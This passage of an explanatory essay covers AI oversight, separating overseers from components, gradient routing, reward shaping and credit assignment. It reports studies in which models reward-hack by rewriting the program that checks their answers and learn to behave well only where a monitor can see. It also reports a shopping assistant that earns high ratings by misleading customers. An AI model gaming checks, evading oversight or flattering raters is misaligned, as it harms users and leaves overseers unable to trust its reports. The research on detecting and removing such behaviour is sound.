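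The larger experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock but doesn't say when the access should end. One copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played the agent, and another, trained separately, played the human. When training began, the agent asked and the simulated human oversaw at about 85% of risky steps and 40 to 50% of safe ones. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% and 2.7%, so the models mostly learned to stop asking and overseeing at safe steps.

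Overman and Bayati set the costs of asking and overseeing at 3 each so that selective oversight would be the best strategy. No people took part, and the costs don't measure anyone's time. In the smart-lock scenario, overseeing only the two risky steps has an expected score of about 21, compared with −18 for overseeing everything and −32 for overseeing nothing. The choices were also fairly clear-cut, because acting alone at a risky step carried at least a 50% chance of a penalty of 18 or more, while safe steps carried no risk. A reviewer of real agents would also face many steps with a small chance of serious harm, and would need an accurate estimate of that chance to decide well which steps to check.

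## Can the overseer and the component be separated?

In Overman and Bayati's largest experiment, the agent and its overseer began as copies of one Qwen model and then trained separately. They ended up with different parameters, but everything they knew beforehand came from the same data. Separation is therefore a matter of degree, and it helps to ask four questions about any overseer and component:

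- Do they share parameters? If so, training that changes one can also change the other.
- Do they have the same information? An overseer that sees only what the component sees will tend to miss what the component misses.
- Do they have the same objective? They may disagree about which rewards matter, how much later rewards count, or both.
- Do they learn from the same training signal? If so, a fault in that signal can mislead both.

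| Arrangement | Parameters | Information | Objective | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Shared | Same | One in training, though the network may learn several | Same |
| Policy with a value head | Often mostly shared | Same | Choosing actions; predicting reward | Both come from the same rewards |
| Manager and workers | Usually separate, sometimes with shared lower layers | Workers also see the manager's instructions | The whole task; the current subgoal | Task reward; reward for reaching subgoals |
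| Second model | Separate, though both may start as copies | The designer decides | The designer decides | The designer decides |
| Human reviewer | Separate | The person often sees less of the system's state but knows more about its purpose | Different | The component may learn from the person's judgments |

A value head is a second output of a policy network that predicts how much reward is still to come. During training, actions that turn out better than predicted become more likely. The value head can therefore make the policy more far-sighted, but it can't stop the policy from acting. Some designs separate the value head and the policy further. *After Cooperation Is Learned* (Hao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) mentions one method that trains them in separate phases and another that gives each its own internal representation.

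In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a manager sets subgoals and workers learn to reach them. Suppose the manager decides every ten steps, the workers decide every step, and both apply a discount factor of 0.9 per decision. A reward 100 steps away is then ten decisions away for the manager, which gives it 35% of its full weight, while a worker gives it less than 0.003%. The workers are short-sighted by design, and the manager compensates by rewarding them for steps that help later.

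How much conflict remains depends on which rewards the workers receive. In the running example, a worker with γ1 = 0.2 values A at 1 and B at 0.6. If the worker receives the task's rewards, the manager has to add an immediate bonus of more than 0.4 to get it to choose B. If the worker receives only the manager's rewards, A's reward doesn't affect its choice. But a worker rewarded only for its subgoal may damage the larger task while pursuing it, so the manager has to choose subgoals carefully.

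The overseer can be less far-sighted than the part it supervises. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain algorithms, describes such a design in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (2020). Programmers write an inner algorithm that learns about the world, makes plans and acts. An outer layer monitors it as it runs and sends rewards or other signals to steer it toward particular goals. Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly like this, with older regions steering the neocortex, which makes the long-term plans. When someone tries a new food and loves it, the older regions give the neocortex a new goal, and the neocortex may then make elaborate plans to get the food again.

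Byrnes contrasts this with the process that Hubinger and colleagues describe, in which training searches for an inner algorithm that nobody wrote. In a steered optimizer, the programmers know where the boundary between the two layers is, but they still wouldn't know the inner layer's goals at a given moment, because those depend on what it has learned. Byrnes knew of no working example in 2020, and he has since called the post old and pointed readers to his later work.

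### When the division is only a description

When no designer has drawn a boundary, researchers may try to infer one from a system's choices. With a linear control cost, that is impossible even in principle. A long-run self that restrains a short-run self gets

u(x) − ψ[max v₁(y) − v₁(x)]

from choosing x, where u is its own value, v₁ is the short-run self's value and y can be any available option. Rearranging gives

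[u(x) + ψv₁(x)] − ψ max v₁(y)

If we write v for ψv₁, this is the value that Gul and Pesendorfer's single agent, whose preferences include temptation, gets from choosing x. The two models therefore predict the same choice from each menu and the same ranking of menus.

A different cost rule could fit the choices better, but it wouldn't show how many selves there are, because Fudenberg and Levine's game still reduces to a single optimization when costs are convex.

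Embrey accepts that such "as if" models can predict behavior accurately, but points out that they don't explain how people reach their decisions. That explanation matters to anyone who wants to change the behavior. In standard theory, people make bad decisions about the future because they underestimate how likely or how large a consequence is, or discount it too heavily. Embrey's framework adds that people may sometimes act without considering the future at all.

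An experiment could distinguish heavy discounting from acting without thinking. Suppose a system often takes A, and we raise B's delayed reward from 3 to 30. An agent with a discount factor of 0.2 now values B at 6 and should switch. An agent that takes A because it sometimes doesn't evaluate its options will still take A about as often. Even if the agent keeps taking A, this would not prove that it has two parts, since a single decision process could have occasional lapses.

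### What brain scans show

Brain imaging adds to the evidence from people's choices. In *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*, McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004) scanned people's brains while they chose between earlier and later payments. Parts of the limbic system, involved in emotion and reward, were more active when one of the payments was immediate. Regions of the prefrontal and parietal cortex were equally active whatever the delay. When people chose the later payment, these cortical regions were more active relative to the limbic ones. In *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards*, McClure, Ericson and colleagues (2007) extended the work to thirsty people choosing between small amounts of juice or water, with delays of minutes instead of weeks.

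These results fit a short-sighted component and a patient overseer, but a region that computes a single overall value for each reward would also respond more strongly to immediate rewards, because people value them more. Kable and Glimcher (2007) scanned ten people choosing between earlier and later rewards and argued for a single signal of this kind. *Neural Correlates of Time Versus Money in Product Evaluation* lists their study as evidence that the brain explicitly represents the subjective value of potential rewards. *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices* cites support for the single-system view from diet studies, in which one region near the front of the brain seems to combine how healthy a food is with how good it tastes.

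Both sides of the dispute may be partly right. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, a review of the field, reports that researchers disagree about what each region contributes. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification*, a brain-stimulation study, reports that a region toward the back of the brain helps people wait by focusing them on their own future, and that its interactions with the striatum change the value signals in the striatum. A brain could therefore have one main value signal and a separate region that changes it.

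None of this shows how a neural network is organized. But researchers can do things to a network that they can't do to a person, such as replacing a single internal signal and running the same decision again.

### Two goals in one maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for that corner.

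In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would gave 71.4%. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps, so the network seemed to respond to cheese that looked close. This resembles the behavior of the dieter in Peysakhovich's simulation, who ate the donut only when starting near it.

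They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. By eye, they found 11 channels that tracked the cheese. To test these channels, they replaced the activity in them with activity from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move where the paths split in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when it had the cheese in the same place.

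Changing one of the 32,768 numbers at that point could often send the network to a location the researchers chose, though not to every location. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average probability of each move along the direct path to a chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

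The network's two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, were partly independent. Mini and colleagues recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese, and subtracting that difference made the network less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar signal for the corner made it more likely to go there, and the two edits worked together. But adding the cheese signal did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner signal did not reduce corner-seeking.

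This is good evidence that a network trained on one reward can learn more than one goal, but weaker evidence for an overseer and a component, because neither goal supervised the other, the study did not identify a mechanism that chose between them, and the goals did not differ in how much weight they gave to the future. Because the network tracked the cheese in several ways, removing the 11 channels might leave much of the cheese-seeking intact.

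### Putting a behavior in a chosen place

Designers can try to create a boundary during training instead of looking for one afterwards. Ordinary training adjusts all of a network's parameters in response to each example. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, limits which parts each example can change. For a simple update, we can write this as

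change in parameter = −η × m × gradient

where η is the learning rate and m is a number that the designer sets for that example and part of the network. With m = 1, the example changes the parameter as usual. With m = 0, it leaves the parameter alone. The network still uses all its parts to produce its output.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost. They wanted an agent that went to the diamond and avoided the ghost, but in most episodes the training process couldn't tell which of the two the agent had reached. The agent had two expert modules and a gate that decided how much weight each received. Training worked as follows:

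1. If the overseer could see that the agent had reached the diamond, only the diamond expert learned from the episode, and the gate learned to favor that expert.
2. If the overseer could see that the agent had reached the ghost, the ghost expert and the gate learned in the same way.
3. If the overseer couldn't see which it was, the whole network learned as usual.
4. After training, the researchers used only the diamond expert.

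Gradient routing produced useful behavior even when each square had only a 1% chance of being under oversight. At 5%, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight. It could also learn from unlabeled episodes, which one of the other methods discarded. That method never learned the task, however long it trained.

Cloud and colleagues explain this with a process they call absorption. Once the labeled examples have created a useful feature in one module, that feature also reduces the network's errors on similar unlabeled examples, so training does less to teach the other modules the same thing. When the researchers confined a language model's learning about the token for "California" to one internal number, that number also became associated with Oregon, Colorado and Texas.

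Later work partly supports this account. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, directing biology articles to a small set of parameters, and then set those parameters to zero. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn what it had lost. A model trained without biology and related subjects needed the same amount, while one that had "unlearned" biology through fine-tuning needed a seventh as much. In smaller models, the researchers also found that unlabeled examples mostly changed the designated parameters, as absorption predicts. Less information leaked into other parameters as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest of these is very small.

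*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on reward hacking. The researchers gave an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model arithmetic puzzles and had it return both its answer and the program that checked it, so the model could cheat by changing the program. A monitor recognized only one of three kinds of cheating. Flagged attempts changed only a set of added parameters that they planned to delete, while other attempts could also change a second set that they planned to keep.

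Before the deletion, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, it almost never cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than it had before the training. When the researchers added and deleted the same parameters but did not route the flagged attempts, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the routing was needed to nearly eliminate cheating. The kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't recognize barely appeared during training, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether this method can remove them.

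A second experiment used a 32-billion-parameter model and recordings of other models doing programming tasks. Half the recordings contained cheating, but only a fifth of those were labeled. When the researchers instructed the model trained with routing to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did. The model before this training cheated on about 30%, as did a model trained only on honest recordings, and a model trained without routing cheated on about 80%. Each method had only one training run. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods produced little cheating, so they were harder to tell apart.

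It is less clear why the method works. Ward and colleagues did not find the strong separation between parameter updates that Shilov and colleagues had reported, and they call their own evidence for absorption weak. The designated parameters may instead make cheating so likely during training that further examples of it cause little learning anywhere in the network. In that case, deleting those parameters could remove the behavior without showing that the rest of the network had a cleanly separate function.

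These experiments separated knowledge or types of behavior, not time horizons. To isolate a short-sighted component in the same way, a designer would need reliable labels for at least some short-sighted actions. Taking an immediate reward would not be a good enough sign of short-sightedness, since a patient agent also does this when nothing better is coming.

### How joint training can undo a separation

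Even a clear boundary may not last if the two parts keep training together. Two studies, one by Cloud and colleagues and one by Ward and colleagues, found that when rewards depend on an overseer with blind spots, a system may learn to behave well only where the overseer can judge it. Gradient routing avoids rewarding this directly, because it uses the overseer's verdict to determine which parameters change and leaves the reward unchanged. A developer can also freeze the overseer, as some methods do when computing approval. Training then can't change the overseer, but the component can still adapt to it.

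Shared parameters also mean that an improvement in one part can damage the other. Hao and colleagues studied this in pairs of agents that had already learned to cooperate. In one game, an agent had to give up some of its harvest to clean a shared resource, which preserved the supply for later. They continued training from the same starting point in three ways. In the first, the value head's prediction errors could change the layers it shared with the policy. In the second, the value head still learned but couldn't change those layers. In the third, there was no value head.

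Hao and colleagues also multiplied all the rewards by a constant. This doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes the value head's errors larger. In the main experiments, larger rewards made the version with shared learning more likely to stop cooperating. The version that blocked the value head's changes nearly always kept cooperating, and the version without a value head had no confirmed failures. They confirmed a failure only after an agent pair had failed five tests in a row, so brief lapses did not affect the result.

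The effect depended on the training method. With other settings, either all three versions kept cooperating or even the one without a value head failed. Sharing parameters is therefore a risk in some conditions, and separating them doesn't remove every source of failure.

Even when the value head is blocked from changing the policy's parameters directly, it can still slow the policy's learning. Many training methods limit the total length of each update by shrinking any update that exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 1, the policy's part of the update has length 0.6, and the value head's part has length 0.8. Since the two parts affect different parameters, the total length is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, which is within the limit. If larger rewards make the value head's part ten times as long, the total is about 8. The training method then shrinks the whole update to a length of 1, which leaves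 the policy with about an eighth of its earlier step.

Shared parameters or training data can also give the overseer and the component the same blind spots. Suppose each of them mistakes a harmful action for a safe one with probability p, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ. The probability that both make the mistake is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 5%, an overseer catches 95% of the component's mistakes if its own mistakes are independent of them. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, both make the mistake 2.6% of the time, so the overseer catches only about 48% of the component's mistakes. If the correlation is 1, it catches none. An overseer's accuracy alone therefore isn't enough to predict how useful it will be, so designers also need to test it on the cases that the component gets wrong.

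### What separation costs

Giving the overseer its own parameters usually requires more computing. If a second model of the same size judges every action, running the system takes about twice as much computing. Training also takes more computing, because both models have to learn many of the same facts. For a similar reason, Byrnes would use one model both to work out what a system's rewards mean and to act on them. A system rewarded for making paperclips, for example, needs the same understanding of paperclips to recognize where its rewards come from and to make paperclips.

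Gradient routing avoids the need for a second full model, but it can impair the rest of what the model learns. Shilov and colleagues found that it slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. In the first language-model tests, Cloud and colleagues found that performance on other text got worse as they routed more data. Skills often overlap, so deleting one may also damage another. When Cloud and colleagues removed the parts of a larger model that they had assigned to virology, its performance on ordinary text also became much worse, although a little further training recovered most of the loss.

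In Ward and colleagues' experiments, the method often did worse on the intended task than penalizing the behavior that the monitor flagged. One possible reason is that honest attempts also change the parameters that the researchers later delete, so some useful skills disappear with the cheating. Training can also stall if the full model cheats in every attempt, because it then has no honest attempts to learn from. To protect the intended skill, the researchers usually spent part of the training on the model in its final form, with the temporary parameters switched off. Without this step, performance fell to nearly zero in two of six small test environments but did not change significantly in the arithmetic puzzles.

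Whether separation is worth the cost depends partly on how much harm it prevents. In the example with 5% error rates, suppose the overseer's mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 with the component's. Replacing it with an independent overseer would prevent about 24 more harmful actions in every 1,000. If each harmful action would cost H, the designer should be willing to pay up to about 0.024H more per action for the independent overseer. That amount could easily justify a second model for an agent that makes payments, but perhaps not for one that suggests film titles.

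As a compromise, a designer can let the overseer read the component's internal features but prevent the overseer's training from changing them, as Hao and colleagues did with the value head. This avoids computing the features twice and protects the component from the overseer's errors during training. But if the component's features leave out something important, the overseer can't detect it either, unless it also receives the original input directly.

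## Which training choices make a system look further ahead?

An overseer has less work if training makes the component more far-sighted. Designers can try to do this by changing how much weight training gives to later rewards, how it divides credit among actions, or what it rewards. Each choice affects which behavior earns reward during training, but a system that behaves patiently in training may still have learned a short-sighted objective.

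### The discount factor and the number of steps

In the running example, training favors B when the discount factor γ is above 1/3 and A when it is lower. Longer delays require a higher factor to favor B. With γ = 0.99, training would favor B at delays of up to 109 steps, compared with 10 when γ = 0.9.

How far ahead a system looks also depends on the length of a step, as it did for the manager and workers. If a language model writes 200 tokens per reply, a discount factor of 0.99 per token leaves a reward that comes one reply later with 13% of its value, while the same factor applied per reply leaves it with 99%.

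Training can also add up the actual rewards for n steps and estimate the rest. The credit for an action is then

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

where V(sₙ) is the estimated value of the state that the system reaches after n steps. With n = 1 and no V, B earns no credit because its reward comes a step too late, so the system learns to take A. With n = 1 and an accurate V, B earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and the system learns to take B. Crediting few steps therefore makes a system short-sighted only if the estimate is missing or inaccurate.

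A larger n reduces the effect of errors in V. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 in V changes the credit by 0.9 when n = 1 but by only about 0.35 when n = 10. However, with a larger n the credit includes more actual rewards, which vary by chance from one attempt to the next.

### Long tasks with a single reward

Language-model agents often receive one reward at the end of a long task. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a typical setup. At each turn, the model reasons, takes an action such as calling an external tool, and sees the result. Its final answer earns a reward of 1 or 0. This setup has no early rewards for the model to favor, but it makes it hard to tell which turns mattered.

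A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. GRPO rescales these differences and credits every turn in an attempt equally. In a successful attempt with 40 turns, a pointless search gets as much credit as the decisive step. Training can separate useful steps from pointless ones over many attempts, but longer tasks require more attempts.

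In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to divide the credit more finely by having the model look back over its own attempt and judge the value of each step. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, they report success rates 7.7% higher than GRPO's on WebShop, a simulated online store, and 13.8% higher on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

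Judging single steps gives noisier estimates than scoring the whole attempt, so *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two. The mix at each step depends on how improbable the model's response was. Training already calculates this, so the method needs almost no extra computing. It had the highest average success rates among the methods compared on the same two benchmarks, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

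These results may not extend to much longer tasks. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), researchers have tested credit-assignment methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more. At that length, estimating the value of every turn takes a lot of computation and becomes unreliable. Assigning credit in finer detail could also make a system more short-sighted if the estimates reward steps that look good at the time without capturing their effect on the final result.

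### Rewarding the whole conversation

In a conversation, a model often chooses between answering now and asking a question first. A quick answer looks more helpful, but a question may lead to a better result later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that standard fine-tuning rewards each reply by itself and so gives models little reason to ask.

Their method scores a reply as follows:

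1. A second language model, which plays a user with a particular goal, continues the conversation from that reply.
2. The simulation runs for up to w further turns, where each turn is a message from the user and a reply from the model.
3. The training process scores the whole conversation, adding points for success at the task and for engaging with the user, and subtracting points for length.
4. It repeats the simulation and averages the scores. The main experiments used w = 2 and three simulations per reply.

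Wu and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways with these scores. They compared the results with the original model and with the same model instructed to ask questions. In the tests, a simulated user wanted help with a document, a coding problem or a math problem. The table gives the results for a version that learned from pairs of better and worse replies as it generated them:

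| Measure | Original model | Original model told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document's similarity to the target text (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Pass rate of code | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct math answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity on documents (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Tokens per document conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |

The trained model performed tasks 18.5% better on average than the instructed model in relative terms, but it still failed at most of the coding and math problems. Interactivity improved much more, which is less surprising because training rewarded it directly.

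The best evidence that the longer horizon helped comes from the document task. A version that used the same kinds of reward but scored only the immediate reply (w = 0) did worse than versions that looked ahead one to three turns. In one coding example, a judge of immediate helpfulness gave a higher score to a reply that guessed what the user wanted. A reply that asked the user got the higher look-ahead score, because the user's answer led to correct code within the next few turns.

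The model also learned to ask for clarification when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it answered clear questions directly only 72% of the time, down from 90% for the original model. It asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. Some complained that CollabLLM asked them to repeat information. The experiment supports looking a few turns ahead in a conversation, but it doesn't test whether the model came to look further ahead in anything else.

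### Adding rewards along the way

Instead of extending the horizon, a designer can add rewards for progress toward a distant goal, which is called reward shaping. The added rewards can teach the wrong behavior. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal, and it learned to ride in circles to collect the reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

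F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted total of these added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

All the potentials in between cancel. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as the sequence gets longer if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer can make it zero by giving final states a potential of zero. Shaping then changes every policy's value from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the same. An agent that rides in a circle gains nothing from shaping in the long run. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

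Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as giving the agent different initial value estimates. It can help an agent find a distant reward sooner, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

This guarantee is a disadvantage if the problem is a low discount factor. Suppose a component has γ1 = 0.2, and we shape its rewards using 0.2 in the formula. The values of A and B start at 1 and 0.6 and both fall by Φ(s₀), so the component still prefers A.

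The result changes if we use the overseer's discount factor of 0.9 and set each state's potential to the overseer's value for the best course from that state. The potential is then 2.7 before the choice, 3 after B and 0 at the end. The shaped reward for A is 1 − 2.7 = −1.7. For B it is 0.9 × 3 − 2.7 = 0, and for the step after B it is 3 − 3 = 0. The component therefore prefers B whatever its own discount factor. Taking A would lose it 1.7, the same amount the overseer would lose. The same method works for longer tasks, because the shaped reward is zero for the overseer's best action and negative for anything worse.

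The designer has to know the overseer's values, which is nearly the same as having already solved the task. But rough estimates may be enough. In this example, the component would choose B if the potential after B were above about 0.57.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on added rewards that are simpler than potential-based ones but can change which policy is best.

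### Feedback after the consequences

Looking further ahead does not help if the reward depends on a mistaken prediction. A person who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat has to guess how the purchase will turn out, so the assistant can earn a higher rating by making the person too optimistic.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a method in which the rater sees a simulated outcome before judging the assistant. In their main setting, a customer needs a product with a particular feature and has three options, whose features only the assistant can see. After the chat, the customer chooses an option or buys nothing. With immediate feedback, the rater judges the assistant at this point, while with hindsight feedback, the rater first learns whether the product meets the customer's needs.

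The assistant's description of the product affects the simulation only through the customer's choice, so a more favorable description can't itself improve the outcome. The assistant can still influence which outcome occurs, and rewarding observed outcomes has its own dangers.

Liang and colleagues measured the customer's actual benefit on a scale from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulated the customer and the outcomes, and rated the assistant. It produced 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

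A seven-billion-parameter assistant trained on immediate feedback received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average benefit was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the benefit to 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when the assistant's own smaller model simulated the outcomes, so the simulation didn't have to be especially accurate.

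They then tested a larger assistant with 200 people, who received prepared answers from one of the two trained versions:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

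People were about equally satisfied at first, so a developer who looked only at the first rating would have missed the difference. Training on shopping conversations also improved accuracy on a separate set of tests for false statements, from 0.44 to 0.50, while immediate feedback lowered it to 0.43.

These results concern the rater's information more than the system's patience. The raters who gave immediate feedback didn't necessarily care less about the future, but they knew less about it. Hindsight also has to cover enough time. Liang and colleagues show that if a rater sees N steps of consequences, ignoring the rest can change the comparison between two policies by at most

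γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, rewards after step 10 can add at most about 3.1 to the discounted total, and rewards after step 50 can add at most about 0.05. A shopping assistant may need to look only a few steps ahead, but career advice could have important effects for years.

### Too little exploration or too short a horizon?

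A system may settle for a small reward because it gives little weight to later rewards, or because it hasn't explored enough to find a larger one. In the bandit experiments described earlier, the language models left many buttons untried. To test whether the models could use better information, Schmied and colleagues had them try every button at the start. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, then nearly matched UCB, a standard algorithm that favors buttons with high average payouts or few tries.

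The model therefore had more trouble collecting information than using it. This test alone does not rule out a short horizon, because a short-sighted system also undervalues information. Once it has tried every button, such a system can do well by choosing the one with the highest average payout.

Two other results make a short horizon less likely as the full explanation. When Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the bandits, they credited each choice with the rewards that followed it, yet the models still explored too little. In the test that showed the knowing-doing gap described earlier, the largest model calculated UCB's scores, which already include the value of exploring, but even when it correctly identified the best button, it chose that button only 21% of the time.

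The smallest model, with two billion parameters, also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its record, even if that button gave low rewards. In one test it did so 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. Someone who saw only these choices might mistake copying for impatience.

A bonus of 1 for trying each new button during fine-tuning increased the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%. Training on 32,000 examples of UCB's play brought the small model close to UCB's performance. These remedies might not help a system that already knows both rewards and still chooses A. To test for such impatience, a researcher could tell the system all the payouts and vary only the delay.

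### When a shorter horizon works better

A system that plans further ahead relies more heavily on its predictions, so looking further ahead isn't always desirable, even when the designer cares about later rewards. Suppose the system can take a certain reward of 1.5 now or choose one of 20 options that pay a step later. Each option pays 1, but the system's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about 2.9.

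With γ = 0.9, the system values that option at about 2.6 and chooses it over the 1.5, although it is really worth only 0.9. With γ = 0.4, it values the option at about 1.1 and correctly takes the 1.5. With 25 times as much data, the errors shrink to a fifth and the highest estimate averages about 1.4, so the system makes the right choice even with γ = 0.9. But a low discount factor can also cause mistakes. If one option really paid 3, the system with γ = 0.4 would miss it.

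Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analyze this effect. They distinguish the discount factor that reflects what the designer wants, which we can call γ2, from a lower factor γ that the system uses to plan. The designer still judges the resulting policy by γ2. Jiang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from planning with γ is no more than

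Rmax(γ2 − γ) / [(1 − γ2)(1 − γ)] + [2Rmax / (1 − γ)²] × √[log(2KP/δ) / (2m)]

Rmax is the largest possible reward, K is the number of state-action pairs, and m is the number of observations of each pair. P is the number of policies that would be best at γ for at least one way the environment could respond to actions.

The first part is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it falls as the discount factor γ rises. The second part comes from errors in the system's model of its environment. It grows with γ because errors accumulate over a longer horizon and because more policies become possible. When γ = 0, the system takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so only one policy is possible if there are no ties. As γ approaches 1, the number of possible policies grows to at least 256 in an environment with 10 states and two actions. With more possible policies, the system can more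 easily overfit by choosing one that looks good only because of errors in the data.

The formula is too loose for a designer to use in choosing a discount factor. With γ2 = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100Rmax, but the formula's first part alone is 98Rmax when γ = 0.5. The formula does correctly predict that the best γ rises with more data.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random environments with 10 states and two actions, setting γ2 to 0.99. The system built its model from 5 to 50 recorded 10-step sequences. Planning with a factor below 0.99 gave better results. The best factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. They found a similar pattern with a program that plans by simulating possible futures at run time.

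To choose the factor, they split the data into three parts, planned with two and tested the policy on the third, repeating this for each part. The results were close to those of the best fixed factor at each amount of data. But with very little data, this test can favor a short-sighted policy, because a model built from a few observations makes the environment look more predictable than it is.

These environments were small, and each action could lead to any of five states, so they probably contained few rewards that required a long plan. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* explains that, even with a perfect model, the loss from a short horizon depends on the environment's rewards and on how actions change its state. We therefore can't determine the best factor for a language model from these experiments. They do show that a short planning horizon can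 serve a far-sighted goal, so a designer shouldn't assume that a longer horizon would improve a system that plans only a few steps ahead.

### What the choices cost

A higher discount factor makes the total reward noisier. If the reward at each step varies independently with variance σ², the variance of the discounted total is

σ² / (1 − γ²)

If the reward at each step varies independently with variance σ², the discounted total over an unlimited number of steps has variance σ²/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. This is about 5.3σ² when γ = 0.9 and 50σ² when γ = 0.99. A designer who averages separate attempts would therefore need nearly ten times as many to estimate the total equally precisely at γ = 0.99.

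Rare success causes another problem. Suppose an agent succeeds on 2% of its attempts and GRPO compares eight at a time. About 85% of the groups will contain no successes. Every attempt in such a group has a score equal to the group's average, so the comparison gives no training signal.

| Choice | Data | Variance | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More attempts for the same precision | Higher | Grows with the number of attempts |
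| More steps of actual reward | Longer records before each update | Higher, but with less error from V | Little extra |
| Separate credit for each turn | Comparable steps or a way to judge them | Lower only if the estimates are good | Almost none, or extra work by a judging model |
| Whole-conversation reward | Realistic users, real or simulated | Falls as the number of simulations rises | Several extra messages for every reply scored |
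| Potential-based shaping | Enough knowledge to choose Φ | Lower if Φ is close to the true values | Little, once Φ is available |
| Hindsight feedback | Observed or simulated outcomes | Includes luck in the outcomes | A simulation before each rating, unless real outcomes are available |

When Schmied and colleagues let their smallest model reason for up to 512 tokens before each choice instead of 256, it matched a fine-tuned model more than four times its size. But at 500 tokens per choice, a game of 50 choices requires 25,000 tokens, and generating them can take up most of the training time.

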